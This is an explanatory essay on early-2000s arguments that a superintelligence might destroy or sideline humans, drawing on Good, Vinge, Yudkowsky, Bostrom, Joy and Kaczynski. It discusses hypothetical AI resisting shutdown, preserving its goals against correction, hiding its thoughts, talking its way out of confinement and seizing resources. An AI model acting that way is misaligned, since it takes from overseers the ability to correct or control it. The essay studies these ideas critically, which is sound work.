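# Could a superintelligence decide humans are unnecessary? The arguments of the early 2000s and how they stand now

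## The 2001 claim and the ideas it drew on

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Around 2000, a few scientists, programmers and writers were publicly debating how such a machine would treat people and whether it would have any reason to keep them. One version of the argument reached a general audience on 19 April 2001, when the reporter Declan McCullagh published "Making HAL Your Pal" in Wired News, an online technology news service. HAL is the computer that turns against a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

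McCullagh's subject was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 21-year-old researcher who had just released a very long treatise on how to build an AI that would stay benevolent. McCullagh described the worry behind it in one sentence, saying that if a computer becomes smart enough and can harm people, through nanotechnology or in some unexpected way, it might decide that it does not need people or want them around. Yudkowsky's remedy was "Friendly AI", his name for an AI that has the goal of benefiting people and keeps that goal as it changes itself. McCullagh's sentence does not specify what goals the machine would have, how quickly it would become that smart or what it could physically do, and most of the later disagreement is about these questions.

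Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was less than a year old, having been created in July 2000 according to a note in his earlier essay *The Plan to Singularity*. Its long-term purpose, according to a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology, was to design, develop and teach the AI that would become the first to surpass human intelligence. On 18 April, Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told a mailing list that the treatise had started as a small subpaper. After eight months it ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper it belonged to. The finished edition, Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed on 15 June.

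In an email the same day, which McCullagh forwarded to his own mailing list as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) praised the article's headline and summary but complained that there was too much about him. It covered his history and what other people thought of his project, but not what "Friendly AI" specifically proposed. He would have liked it to mention "probabilistic supergoals", which are ultimate aims that the AI itself regards as possibly wrong and so leaves open to correction, or at least to include the words "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do".

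The complaint has some force. In his one-sentence version, McCullagh says that a machine might decide against people but doesn't explain why it would. Yudkowsky also told McCullagh that he had chosen the actions he thought gave the best chance of success, without predicting that success was likely.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea that a machine could become "smart enough" by its own efforts goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) pointed out that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving people.

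The better-known version is in Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The term "intelligence explosion" now covers any feedback loop in which a machine improves its own ability to improve itself. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often drop that condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent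 machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk.

Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably." They show that a machine of this kind could produce a somewhat better successor, but not how much better, or how long each round would take. If every round of improvement gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too much from round to round, and Good offered no measurement of them. He also wrote that, more probably than not, someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

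Good also became less hopeful. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. This reasoning had little to do with the machines' character.

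### The Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea the name McCullagh's readers saw, the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he traces his first printed use of the name to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He set out the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium (Vinge 1993). He argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once such minds drove progress, he argued, it would speed up and would include creating still greater minds on a still shorter timescale. The Singularity is the supposed point at which this makes the future impossible to predict.

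Vinge described routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from nothing. He also took seriously the possibility that none of this would happen. Some participants at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons might compute far more than most people believed. If so, the hardware of the time could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might stall before closing the gap.

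Vinge bluntly rejected Good's condition of docility. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The analogy assumes part of what is in question, because the people who build an AI might design it and choose what it wants, which rabbits never did for humans. Vinge's concept also conflicts somewhat with the claim in Wired News. If nobody can predict anything beyond the Singularity, then nobody can predict that people will come to harm there. Anyone who thinks the danger is likely, and not merely possible, has to find something about the machine that stays predictable as its intelligence grows, and Yudkowsky proposed its goals.

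### Nanotechnology and confinement

The physical half of the claim came from K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. These hypothetical machines, called assemblers, might also be able to copy themselves. A mind that controlled assemblers would not need human factories or workers. It could also build itself better hardware. Yudkowsky cites Drexler's later design for a mechanical computer made of tiny diamond-like rods, and reckons that about a kilogram of such machinery would perform about ten thousand times as many operations per second as a generous estimate for the human brain.

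Drexler also expected superhuman machines, but thought people could use them safely by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. (At that ratio, one minute for them is nearly two years for you.) He argued that over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would then favour the rival. The first argument depends on the masters acting on advice they cannot fully check, and the second on competitors being unable to agree to hold back.

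### Seed AI, supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion starts from what he called a seed AI, an AI designed to understand, modify and improve its own program. In his default scenario, a single seed AI improves itself into a superintelligence and develops nanotechnology as fast as physics allows, which potentially gives it nearly absolute physical power over the world. What happened next would depend almost entirely on the AI's goals, which is why his treatise on benevolence spends so long on how goals are structured.

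He divides goals into supergoals, which a system wants for their own sake, and subgoals, which it wants only because they serve a supergoal. In his example, someone opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and goes to work to make money. Each step is a subgoal, and at the end of the chain is a supergoal, such as a comfortable life. If the person loses the car keys, the train replaces the car in the plan because the car is no longer useful, not because the person has anything against it.

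Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example, in which a mind values some outcome at 23.75 and its absence at 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of causing the outcome is worth 83 per cent of that difference, or 12.29. If the value of the outcome later falls to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the value of the event drops to 8.35, although nothing about the event has changed. A subgoal's value comes only from the goal it serves, so the subgoal loses that value when the plan changes.

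In these terms, a superintelligence "needs" people if its plan includes them as a subgoal. This protects them only weakly, because the reason to keep them disappears once the superintelligence finds a better means to the same end. If their welfare is part of the supergoal, their protection doesn't depend on their being useful.

### What AI could do in 2001

Nobody in 2001 could build anything like a seed AI. The Singularity Institute had not yet written any code, as Yudkowsky told McCullagh, and was asking the public for money to start.

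The wider field was not close either. *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (Stork, 2001), the abstract of a conference keynote, compared the film's computer with the real computers of 2001. Real machines had overtaken the film in chess, hardware and graphics, but they fell far short in speech, language, vision, planning and common sense. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it could do nothing else. In April 2008 Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, still wrote in a set of slides, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that a four-year-old can.

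None of this refutes a conditional claim, but it meant there was no machine on which to test one. Both sides therefore had to argue from analogies, evolution and the logic of goals.

### Three meanings of "does not need us"

McCullagh's wording can describe at least three different events, and people in this debate often misunderstand each other because they have different events in mind.

In one of these ideas, familiar from films, a machine compares itself with people, judges them worthless or obsolete, and gets rid of them. Yudkowsky gives *The Matrix* as an example, with its line comparing people to the dinosaur. He thought such stories came from anthropomorphism, the mistake of expecting a machine to have human motives that nobody gave it. Contempt and rivalry are products of human evolution, so a machine would have them only if a programmer put them there or some other process produced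 them.

A machine can be indifferent to people without judging them. It is pursuing another goal, people take up space and contain matter that it can use, and nothing in its supergoal counts their deaths as a loss. It could know a great deal about people and still ignore them in its decisions, much as a builder may know that there are ants on the site.

The remaining possibility is economic redundancy, where machines do all the work better and more cheaply, and nobody needs human labour. Good had foreseen unemployment from robots in 1962, and Vinge listed the automation of ever higher-level jobs among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity. Vinge also repeats Drexler's grim remark that, given all nanotechnology could do, governments might decide they no longer need citizens. In that case the people in power decide, and the machines may be perfectly obedient.

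Evidence against one of these is not evidence against the others. Proof that machines never feel contempt would not rule out indifference, and a machine with good intentions toward its owner could still put everyone else out of work.

By 2001 there were four main positions on the danger. Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would destroy people without hating them, so its makers had to get the goals right beforehand. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* a year earlier that people were in danger of becoming superfluous and should give up the most dangerous technologies. Optimists expected a more intelligent mind to be kinder, or expected people to join it by extending their own minds. Sceptics, including an AI researcher whom McCullagh quoted, thought the danger was too remote to plan for or considered the discussion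 idle speculation.

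## The case that a superintelligence would destroy people without hating them

Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that a superintelligence could kill everyone for reasons unrelated to its opinion of them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, soon made much the same argument for academic readers. His *Existential Risks* (2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) supplied what became the standard example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

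Neither of them numbered the steps, but combined, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can build an AI that improves itself until it is a superintelligence, and the last stretch may take only days or hours. (See "Would there be time to notice and correct a mistake?")
2. A superintelligence could gain so much physical power that nobody could stop it. (See "Could it gain physical power through nanotechnology or some unforeseen means?")
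3. What it does with this power depends on its supergoals, and intelligence alone does not give it supergoals that favour people. (See "Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people?")
4. Its makers could fail to give it supergoals in which people's welfare counts. (See "Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people?")
5. Under many of the supergoals it might have instead, more matter and more computing power are useful, and people consist of matter and live on a planet full of it. (See "Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people?")
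6. A machine with a bad supergoal would try to keep it, and by the time people noticed, they could no longer change it. (See "Would there be time to notice and correct a mistake?")

Conclusion: unless the makers get the supergoals right beforehand, a superintelligence is likely to destroy people as a side effect of doing something else.

The conclusion needs all six premises. Someone who rejects premise 2, for example, can grant that a badly built machine would have a use for the matter in people's bodies but deny that the machine could obtain it. Premise 4 could mean either that the makers might fail or that they almost certainly will, and the second reading makes the conclusion much more alarming. Yudkowsky held something like the first view in 2001 and the second by 2025.

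### How a subgoal gets its value

Premises 3 and 5 depend on Yudkowsky's account of goals, in which a subgoal is desirable because of the supergoal it serves. A machine values B as a means to A only while it predicts that B will bring about A.

A machine's actions depend on its beliefs as much as on its goals, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a sponge. A mind that wants a wet sponge and knows what water does puts the sponge in water, and so does a mind that wants a burnt sponge and wrongly believes that water burns sponges. Someone watching couldn't tell the two minds apart by this action, and might find out which was which only when the second learned that fire burns sponges.

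Subgoals are really a way of saving computation. Yudkowsky also describes, in words, an ideal version of the goal system that does without them. In symbols, it comes to this:

D(w) = Σ dᵢ × fᵢ(w)

D(a) = Σ p(w | a) × D(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world, fᵢ(w) is how far that state fulfils supergoal i, and dᵢ is how much the machine values that supergoal. The first line multiplies each fᵢ(w) by its dᵢ and sums the results to give the desirability of the state. The second line gives the desirability of an action a, which is the average desirability of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities (strictly, an integral). The machine takes the action with the highest score. No real machine could do the whole calculation, so a real one stores intermediate results, much as a chess program counts pieces even though they matter only as a means of winning.

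In this formula, people's deaths change D(w) only if some fᵢ depends on whether people are alive. If none does, the machine is indifferent to whether they live. An action that kills everyone then gets the same score as one that kills nobody, other things being equal, and any tiny advantage elsewhere decides between them. A machine that hated people would need an extra term that rewarded their suffering or death, and somebody or something would have to put it there.

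This is an ideal, and Yudkowsky did not think that real minds looked like it. He called the human goal system a "godawful mess", and said that anything simple enough for a complete mathematical treatment is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He thought a self-improving AI would treat the formula as a standard and regard its own messier workings as an approximation to it. Someone who doubts that machines will have anything like a fixed set of supergoals also has a reason to doubt premises 3 and 5.

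### Why many goals favour more matter

Yudkowsky calls a subgoal convergent if it serves a wide range of supergoals. His basic example is effectiveness, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the world contains a capable agent pursuing it. The agent doesn't have to be the machine itself, and he remarks that a newcomer from the star Aldebaran with the same goals would do just as well. But the machine's own survival is normally the simplest way to ensure that such an agent exists, so the machine has a reason to preserve itself even without a survival instinct.

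The reasoning about matter is similar. If more computing power or machinery would help a machine fulfil its supergoal more fully, it can get either by taking matter that currently forms something else and rebuilding it as computers or tools. (Yudkowsky calls matter rearranged purely to compute "computronium".) Each extra tonne may help less than the one before, and Yudkowsky concedes that the gain from converting the whole solar system, instead of most of it, might be extremely small. But a small gain is still enough reason to take the matter if nothing in the machine's goals counts against doing so.

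The bodies of everyone alive in 2001 made up roughly one part in twenty trillion of the Earth's mass. Perhaps a machine wouldn't bother to collect them if doing so took more resources than it yielded. But that would help people very little if the machine had a use for the planet they live on.

The premise has limits, some of which Yudkowsky states himself. If a machine achieves a goal that no later event can undo, it has no further reason to exist or to gather anything. He speculates that it might then become inactive, lock on to some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". A machine whose supergoal is to shut itself down also has no use for long-term survival. The most important exception is a machine whose supergoals include people. It would see that converting their bodies into computers would defeat those goals, and it would not be influenced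 by how useful other machines would find the conversion. Yudkowsky says that convergence has no "magical powers" in any specific goal system, and that it is "not a killer problem" for Friendly AI.

He even thought some convergent subgoals would be welcome. A Friendly AI would take up curiosity and self-improvement without anyone programming them in, since both would make it better at helping people. So premise 5 is that gathering resources is a common subgoal, and a dangerous one in a machine whose supergoals leave people out. Researchers have since used mathematics as well as philosophy to study how common it is.

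### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In Yudkowsky's main example of a disaster, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky describes two different ways this could happen.

In one scenario, the AI does want to benefit people. It is working on the proof because somebody asked for it, and it grants such requests as a subgoal of helping. But it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan will kill the person who asked. Yudkowsky compares this to putting your shoes on before your socks. He thought that fairly simple checks would prevent it. People know without much thought that they should check the pavement before dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window, and that opening a bottle of Coke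 needs no such check. A machine could do something similar by estimating how many grams of matter an action would affect and spending more time on the consequences of the big ones. More intelligence would also help, since a machine that can rebuild a solar system can presumably foresee that people will need somewhere to live.

In the other version, proving the hypothesis is the supergoal, perhaps the only one. The programmers presumably wanted the proof for some further reason. They wanted somebody to be alive to read it, and they didn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people for it. The machine has the goal of proving the hypothesis but none of these other concerns. Yudkowsky thought that building it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he also thought that people often proposed subtler versions of the same mistake. To control an AI, they took something they valued only as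 a means and made it the AI's ultimate end. A milder example is an AI that controls a city's traffic and has the sole aim of getting vehicles to their destinations. It might start running over pedestrians to keep up the speed, simply because its goal doesn't include keeping them safe.

Greater intelligence helps only if the AI already wants to benefit people. If the proof is its only supergoal, converting the solar system isn't a mistake by its own standards, and a more intelligent machine will just do it more efficiently. It may understand that its makers would be horrified, but it will use that knowledge only to predict what they will do. The knowledge doesn't make leaving them alive any more desirable to it. A common objection is that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know what people meant. This is a good reply to the short-sighted version of the catastrophe, but not to the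 version in which the proof is the AI's only supergoal.

The example also shows that the exception for one-off goals provides little protection. Finding a proof is about as clear a one-off goal as there could be, since it only has to be done once. The machine would have no reason to go on existing afterwards, but it would already have used up the solar system by then.

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announcing the proof he had found with the company's language model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him guiding the search. The proof doesn't test the thought experiment, which is about a machine that can dismantle planets and that either fails to look ahead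 or has no goal except the proof.

### Paperclips, and Bostrom's estimate of the risk

Bostrom's 2002 example is almost the same. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the Riemann example's terms, the fault is a badly chosen supergoal, since Bostrom says that the makers might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal".

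Bostrom uses the paperclip machine twice in his 2003 paper. He first uses it to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, because its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible. He later uses it to illustrate an accident, in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and the machine begins to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Unlike proving a theorem, making as many paperclips as possible can never be finished, so the machine always has a use for more matter.

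The paperclip example supports premise 3 much better than premise 4. A paperclip machine seems possible, since there is no obvious contradiction in a very intelligent system having a silly goal. (Bostrom later named the general claim the orthogonality thesis.) But the paper doesn't explain what sort of mistake would lead a competent team to build one.

Bostrom also gives the standard argument for the first half of premise 6, that a machine would try to keep its supergoal. If your top goal is X, and you expect that changing yourself to want Y would make X less likely, you have a reason not to change. He compares this to friendship, where someone who is trying to become a person who wants to hurt you isn't really your friend. The argument applies to a mind with a clearly identifiable top goal, and he doubts that humans have one.

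Bostrom found this reassuring because a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, and he therefore recommended building one with an explicit top goal. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that started out with the goal of making paperclips would keep that goal. Yudkowsky was more wary. He listed preserving existing supergoals among the convergent subgoals to avoid, because he thought a Friendly AI should be willing to discover that its programmers had got something wrong. Both thought the starting goals mattered enormously, but Yudkowsky's design would give people some chance to correct them later.

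The 2002 paper addresses the likelihood of disaster with a ranking and a separate number. In the ranking, Bostrom places "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven sudden causes of extinction, which he calls "bangs". It comes below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living, and just above an engineered virus. He offers the order as a starting point for discussion. "Flawed superintelligence" also appears among what he calls "shrieks", futures in which some advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what it could have.

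In "Existential Risks" (2002), Nick Bostrom gives his opinion that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. This figure covers all existential risks together, including comets and a permanent totalitarian world government. He gives no separate figure for superintelligence, so the 25 per cent is not an estimate of the danger from AI.

### Why a machine would not rebel

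Hatred and resentment play no part in the argument so far, and Yudkowsky spends a long chapter explaining why he thought they shouldn't. He asks what would happen if somebody punched an AI in the nose. A person hits back more or less automatically, because evolution has supplied the instinct. A young AI would notice that a fist had struck its nose and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the person had meant to hurt it, that people behave differently when they expect retaliation, and that hitting back now might therefore prevent further punches. Instincts such as retaliation are complicated mechanisms with many parts, and they do not appear in a computer program by themselves.

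People often replied to Yudkowsky that an intelligent AI would see that retaliation was useful and would build an instinct for it into itself. He thought this would be a mistake for the AI. A fast computer has time to think through each case, so the instinct might save it only a millisecond, and it would also go off in situations where retaliating damaged the AI's real goals.

He says much the same about selfishness, which he regards as something evolution adds to a mind. Natural selection favours creatures whose goals revolve around themselves, but nothing comparable happens when a programmer writes a goal system. Suppose somebody who hates the traffic-control AI removes some of its memory chips. The AI has a reason to object, because it needs the memory to predict traffic jams. But it wouldn't necessarily take the attack personally, or even think of the memory as part of "me".

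He discusses rebellion more briefly and calls the idea "outright silly". People resent low status and want to overthrow the chief because, for millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates. An AI without this history could still take actions that people would regard as hostile, but it would not be taking revenge.

Yudkowsky argues against certain explanations of why a machine would turn on people, but most of the behaviour that worries people can still come from convergent subgoals. The traffic controller isn't selfish, but it has a reason to stop people from taking its memory. An AI with a different supergoal could have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the difference in motive may not matter much to the person trying to do so.

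The chapter also explains when a machine would "need" people. Cooperation is a sensible subgoal for any agent whose neighbours have something it wants or could hurt it. Yudkowsky says this is true of an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even of one whose ultimate goal is to exterminate humanity. Either would cooperate while it was roughly people's equal, but would have no reason to continue once it was much stronger. It follows, though he doesn't dwell on it, that a weak machine's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it were strong.

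Yudkowsky also thought it was unnecessarily risky to aim for an AI that would be friendly in return for good treatment. An AI that merely felt it owed people something might "pension us off" with 1 per cent of the galaxy and keep the rest. He admitted this would be a decent outcome, though well short of the best one.

### Two ways of being cautious

Much of what sounds extreme in the treatise comes from its assumptions about speed and power, which Yudkowsky calls "conservative". He means this in an engineer's sense. Somebody who forecasts the revenue of a toll bridge is cautious if they assume that half the expected number of drivers will turn up. The engineer who designs the same bridge is cautious if they assume ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He applies the distinction to AI in a table, which in slightly simplified form looks like this:

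| | A cautious forecaster assumes | A cautious designer of Friendly AI assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | It is slow and needs human help or trials in the real world | It is rapid and self-directed, perhaps with no human input |
| Starting point | An AI needs nearly human intelligence before it can take off | A self-modifying program without general intelligence can begin the process |
| Takeoff | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
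| Changes that Friendliness must survive | Minor changes in intelligence, outlook and design | Drastic changes in all of these |
| Balance of power | The AI must work with people to survive, whatever its supergoals | The AI has its own nanotechnology and need not bargain with anyone |
| Errors | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version to pass the human level must contain no error that people cannot undo |

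A second table adds assumptions for the designer: that the hardware is unreliable, that the AI can hide its thoughts, that there may be millions of AIs and a single bad one is enough to do severe damage, and that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors.

Yudkowsky argues that engineers should plan for the superintelligence scenario. An AI that stays friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it runs the traffic lights, but the reverse may not be true. The stakes are also much higher. He calculates that a 0.1 per cent chance of the superintelligence scenario should count for as much as the certainty of the traffic scenario, because a thousandth of six billion lives is six million, and he estimates that a traffic controller would put a few million at risk. He doesn't fully endorse this way of calculating, but thinks it points in the right direction.

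He also claims that the right-hand column is roughly what will happen. He says he imagines a very powerful AI after a very rapid takeoff "because I think it's actually the most likely scenario", not just because it is the cautious assumption or has the highest stakes. He thinks it is likely because of the intelligence explosion.

One can accept the advice to prepare for a fast takeoff without accepting the forecast that it will happen, just as one can build a bridge for trucks while expecting mostly cars. Evidence that takeoff will be slow counts against the forecast but weakens the advice much less. The advice has drawbacks, though. Yudkowsky acknowledges that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions would make the problem impossible to solve. Designers might also neglect easy precautions. An off switch is nearly useless under the worst-case assumptions in the right-hand column but could be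 very useful under those in the left-hand column, so a designer who took only the worst case seriously might not include one.

### Why the 2001 treatise was hopeful

Yudkowsky expected to succeed by a wide margin. He wrote that the designers should aim for a clean, easy win, because a team that plans on only just succeeding will probably fail.

Yudkowsky was confident partly because he thought an AI that wanted to benefit people would regret the consequences of an ordinary mistake, trace the cause and correct it, making further mistakes less likely. He also expected the less dangerous mistakes to come first. Programmers would see a hundred innocent errors before one that made the AI act in an unfriendly way, several dozen crashes before an error that made it stop wanting to be friendly, and several dozen blatant failures of this last kind before one that escaped their notice. If they had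 never seen such a failure in the laboratory, they could be fairly confident that none had happened unseen. He thought that by the time the AI was intelligent enough to do large-scale damage, it would probably be too intelligent to do so by accident.

All of this is about an AI that wants to correct its mistakes. But the AI would have no motive to repair an error in its supergoal. As Yudkowsky writes, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In his nightmare scenario, an innocent error wipes out an infant AI's goal system without anyone noticing. The damage comes to light when the AI is already clever enough to hide it, but the AI was not clever enough to find it beforehand.

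His order of events also needs time, because dozens of crashes and obvious failures have to happen, and people have to study them, before the AI becomes powerful. This fits the left-hand column of his table better than the right-hand one. If takeoff lasts a few hours, the useful warnings have to come from machines well below the human level, and someone has to show that the lessons carry over to a much more intelligent one. Yudkowsky thought the lessons could carry over if the AI understood and shared the reasons behind its design, but he had no machine on which to test this.

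### From programmed goals to trained ones

Yudkowsky no longer holds the hopeful part of this view. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. As in the 2001 argument, the machine they describe doesn't hate anyone. It wants something else, has a use for the resources that people live on, and is strong enough to take them.

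Premise 4 has changed most, because people now make AI differently. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined programmers who would design a goal system and be able to say what each part did. Developers of modern AI start with a network of adjustable numbers, enormous in quantity, and run a procedure that repeatedly nudges these numbers towards values that give better-scoring output. They understand the procedure, but they do not write the finished system's goals, if it has any, and cannot look them up in the code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted.

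They argue that a system grown in this way will probably not want what its developers trained it to want. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and it produced a taste for sugar because sweetness was then a good guide to nourishing food. People now drink artificially sweetened sodas and use contraception. They understand where their tastes came from, but they have no wish to maximise their offspring. Similarly, training might give an AI preferences that lead to helpful behaviour during training but to very different behaviour when the AI has more options.

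In the 2001 treatise, Yudkowsky considered whether an AI would become selfish if its makers bred successive versions and kept those that did best on mental tests. He thought it probably wouldn't. If the process did damage the AI's friendliness, he expected it to produce a machine whose supergoal was to solve whatever problem was in front of it. This is the machine in the second version of the Riemann catastrophe. In the original story it takes a very stupid programmer to build one, but here selection on test scores produces it without anyone choosing the goal. Modern training isn't breeding, and the remark is a conjecture, but it suggests the kind of mistake that was missing from the paperclip example.

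Training makes some of the older reasoning harder to apply. Bostrom recommended an explicit top goal, but nobody knows how to train a network so that it reliably has one. His argument that a machine will protect its goals is also less certain if the machine has competing tendencies, as humans do. Today's systems don't fit neatly into the second table of assumptions either. Yudkowsky listed opaque thinking among the harder cases, but he put neural networks that cannot see or rewrite their own workings among the easier ones, because their programmers could still change them without having to persuade them.

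The critique of anthropomorphism needs the most revision. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would have humanlike motives only if something put them there. Modern language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of revenge, ambition and fear of death as well as kindness, so there is now an obvious way for them to acquire similar motives. He mentioned a version of this in a 2001 footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature, though it might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. This possibility doesn't clearly favour either side. A system trained on human writing may imitate human cruelty, but it has also learned a great deal about what people care about, which the paperclip machine has no reason to act on.

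A more direct objection to the analogy with evolution is that AI developers can test a system, find behaviour they dislike and train it again. Evolution had no mechanism for checking whether humans had acquired the right desires, or for changing its methods when they hadn't. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that testing and retraining improve how a system behaves while people control it. They reply that the method must also work the first time on a system powerful enough to prevent further correction, and that success with weaker systems doesn't show that it will. This is the same argument as in the last row of the 2001 table, applied to machines whose goals nobody wrote.

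## The case that people would become superfluous and the technology should be given up

Yudkowsky's argument was about a machine with the wrong goals, but Bill Joy worried that people could become superfluous even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) described several ways this might happen and concluded that people should stop developing certain technologies.

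Joy had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessor architectures, and he insisted that he was not a Luddite. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had regarded such talk as science fiction, but he came to expect that by 2030 manufacturers would make machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that this would be enough for an intelligent robot. He thought he might be building the tools for the technology that would replace his species.

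### Dependence, and an elite with no use for workers

Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil quotes in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in his reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

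Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make all their own decisions. They would hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions gave better results, not in a single act of surrender or because the machines seized power. Eventually society would be so complex that nobody could run it without the machines, and turning them off "would amount to suicide".

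Every step on this route is voluntary and looks sensible at the time, which makes it more believable than a robot uprising. But people can depend on something and still have some control over it. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, but they can choose another airline, and investigators can find out why a plane crashed. Kaczynski's conclusion requires the further assumption that people will be unable to tell good machine decisions from bad ones or will have no other system to switch to.

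Alternatively, people might keep control of the machines. Kaczynski thinks a tiny elite would then control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work, so everyone else would be "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out, and a soft-hearted one would keep people like domestic animals, fed, healthy and busy with hobbies.

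Progress in making AI obedient could even make this route easier. Yudkowsky instead had in mind an AI that would care about everybody. In his 2001 treatise he dismissed the fear that only the rich would benefit, arguing that a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". He imagined it offering each person a six-billionth of the solar system. He conceded that the fear would make sense if development were slow and the AI weren't friendly in his sense, which is roughly the situation Kaczynski describes.

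### Moravec's market

Joy found a purely economic version of the case in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec starts with the placental mammals that crossed from North to South America after a land bridge formed millions of years ago. They wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, because their metabolisms and nervous systems were slightly more effective. In a completely free market, he argues, robots would do the same to people. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, incidentally pushing prices beyond what people could afford.

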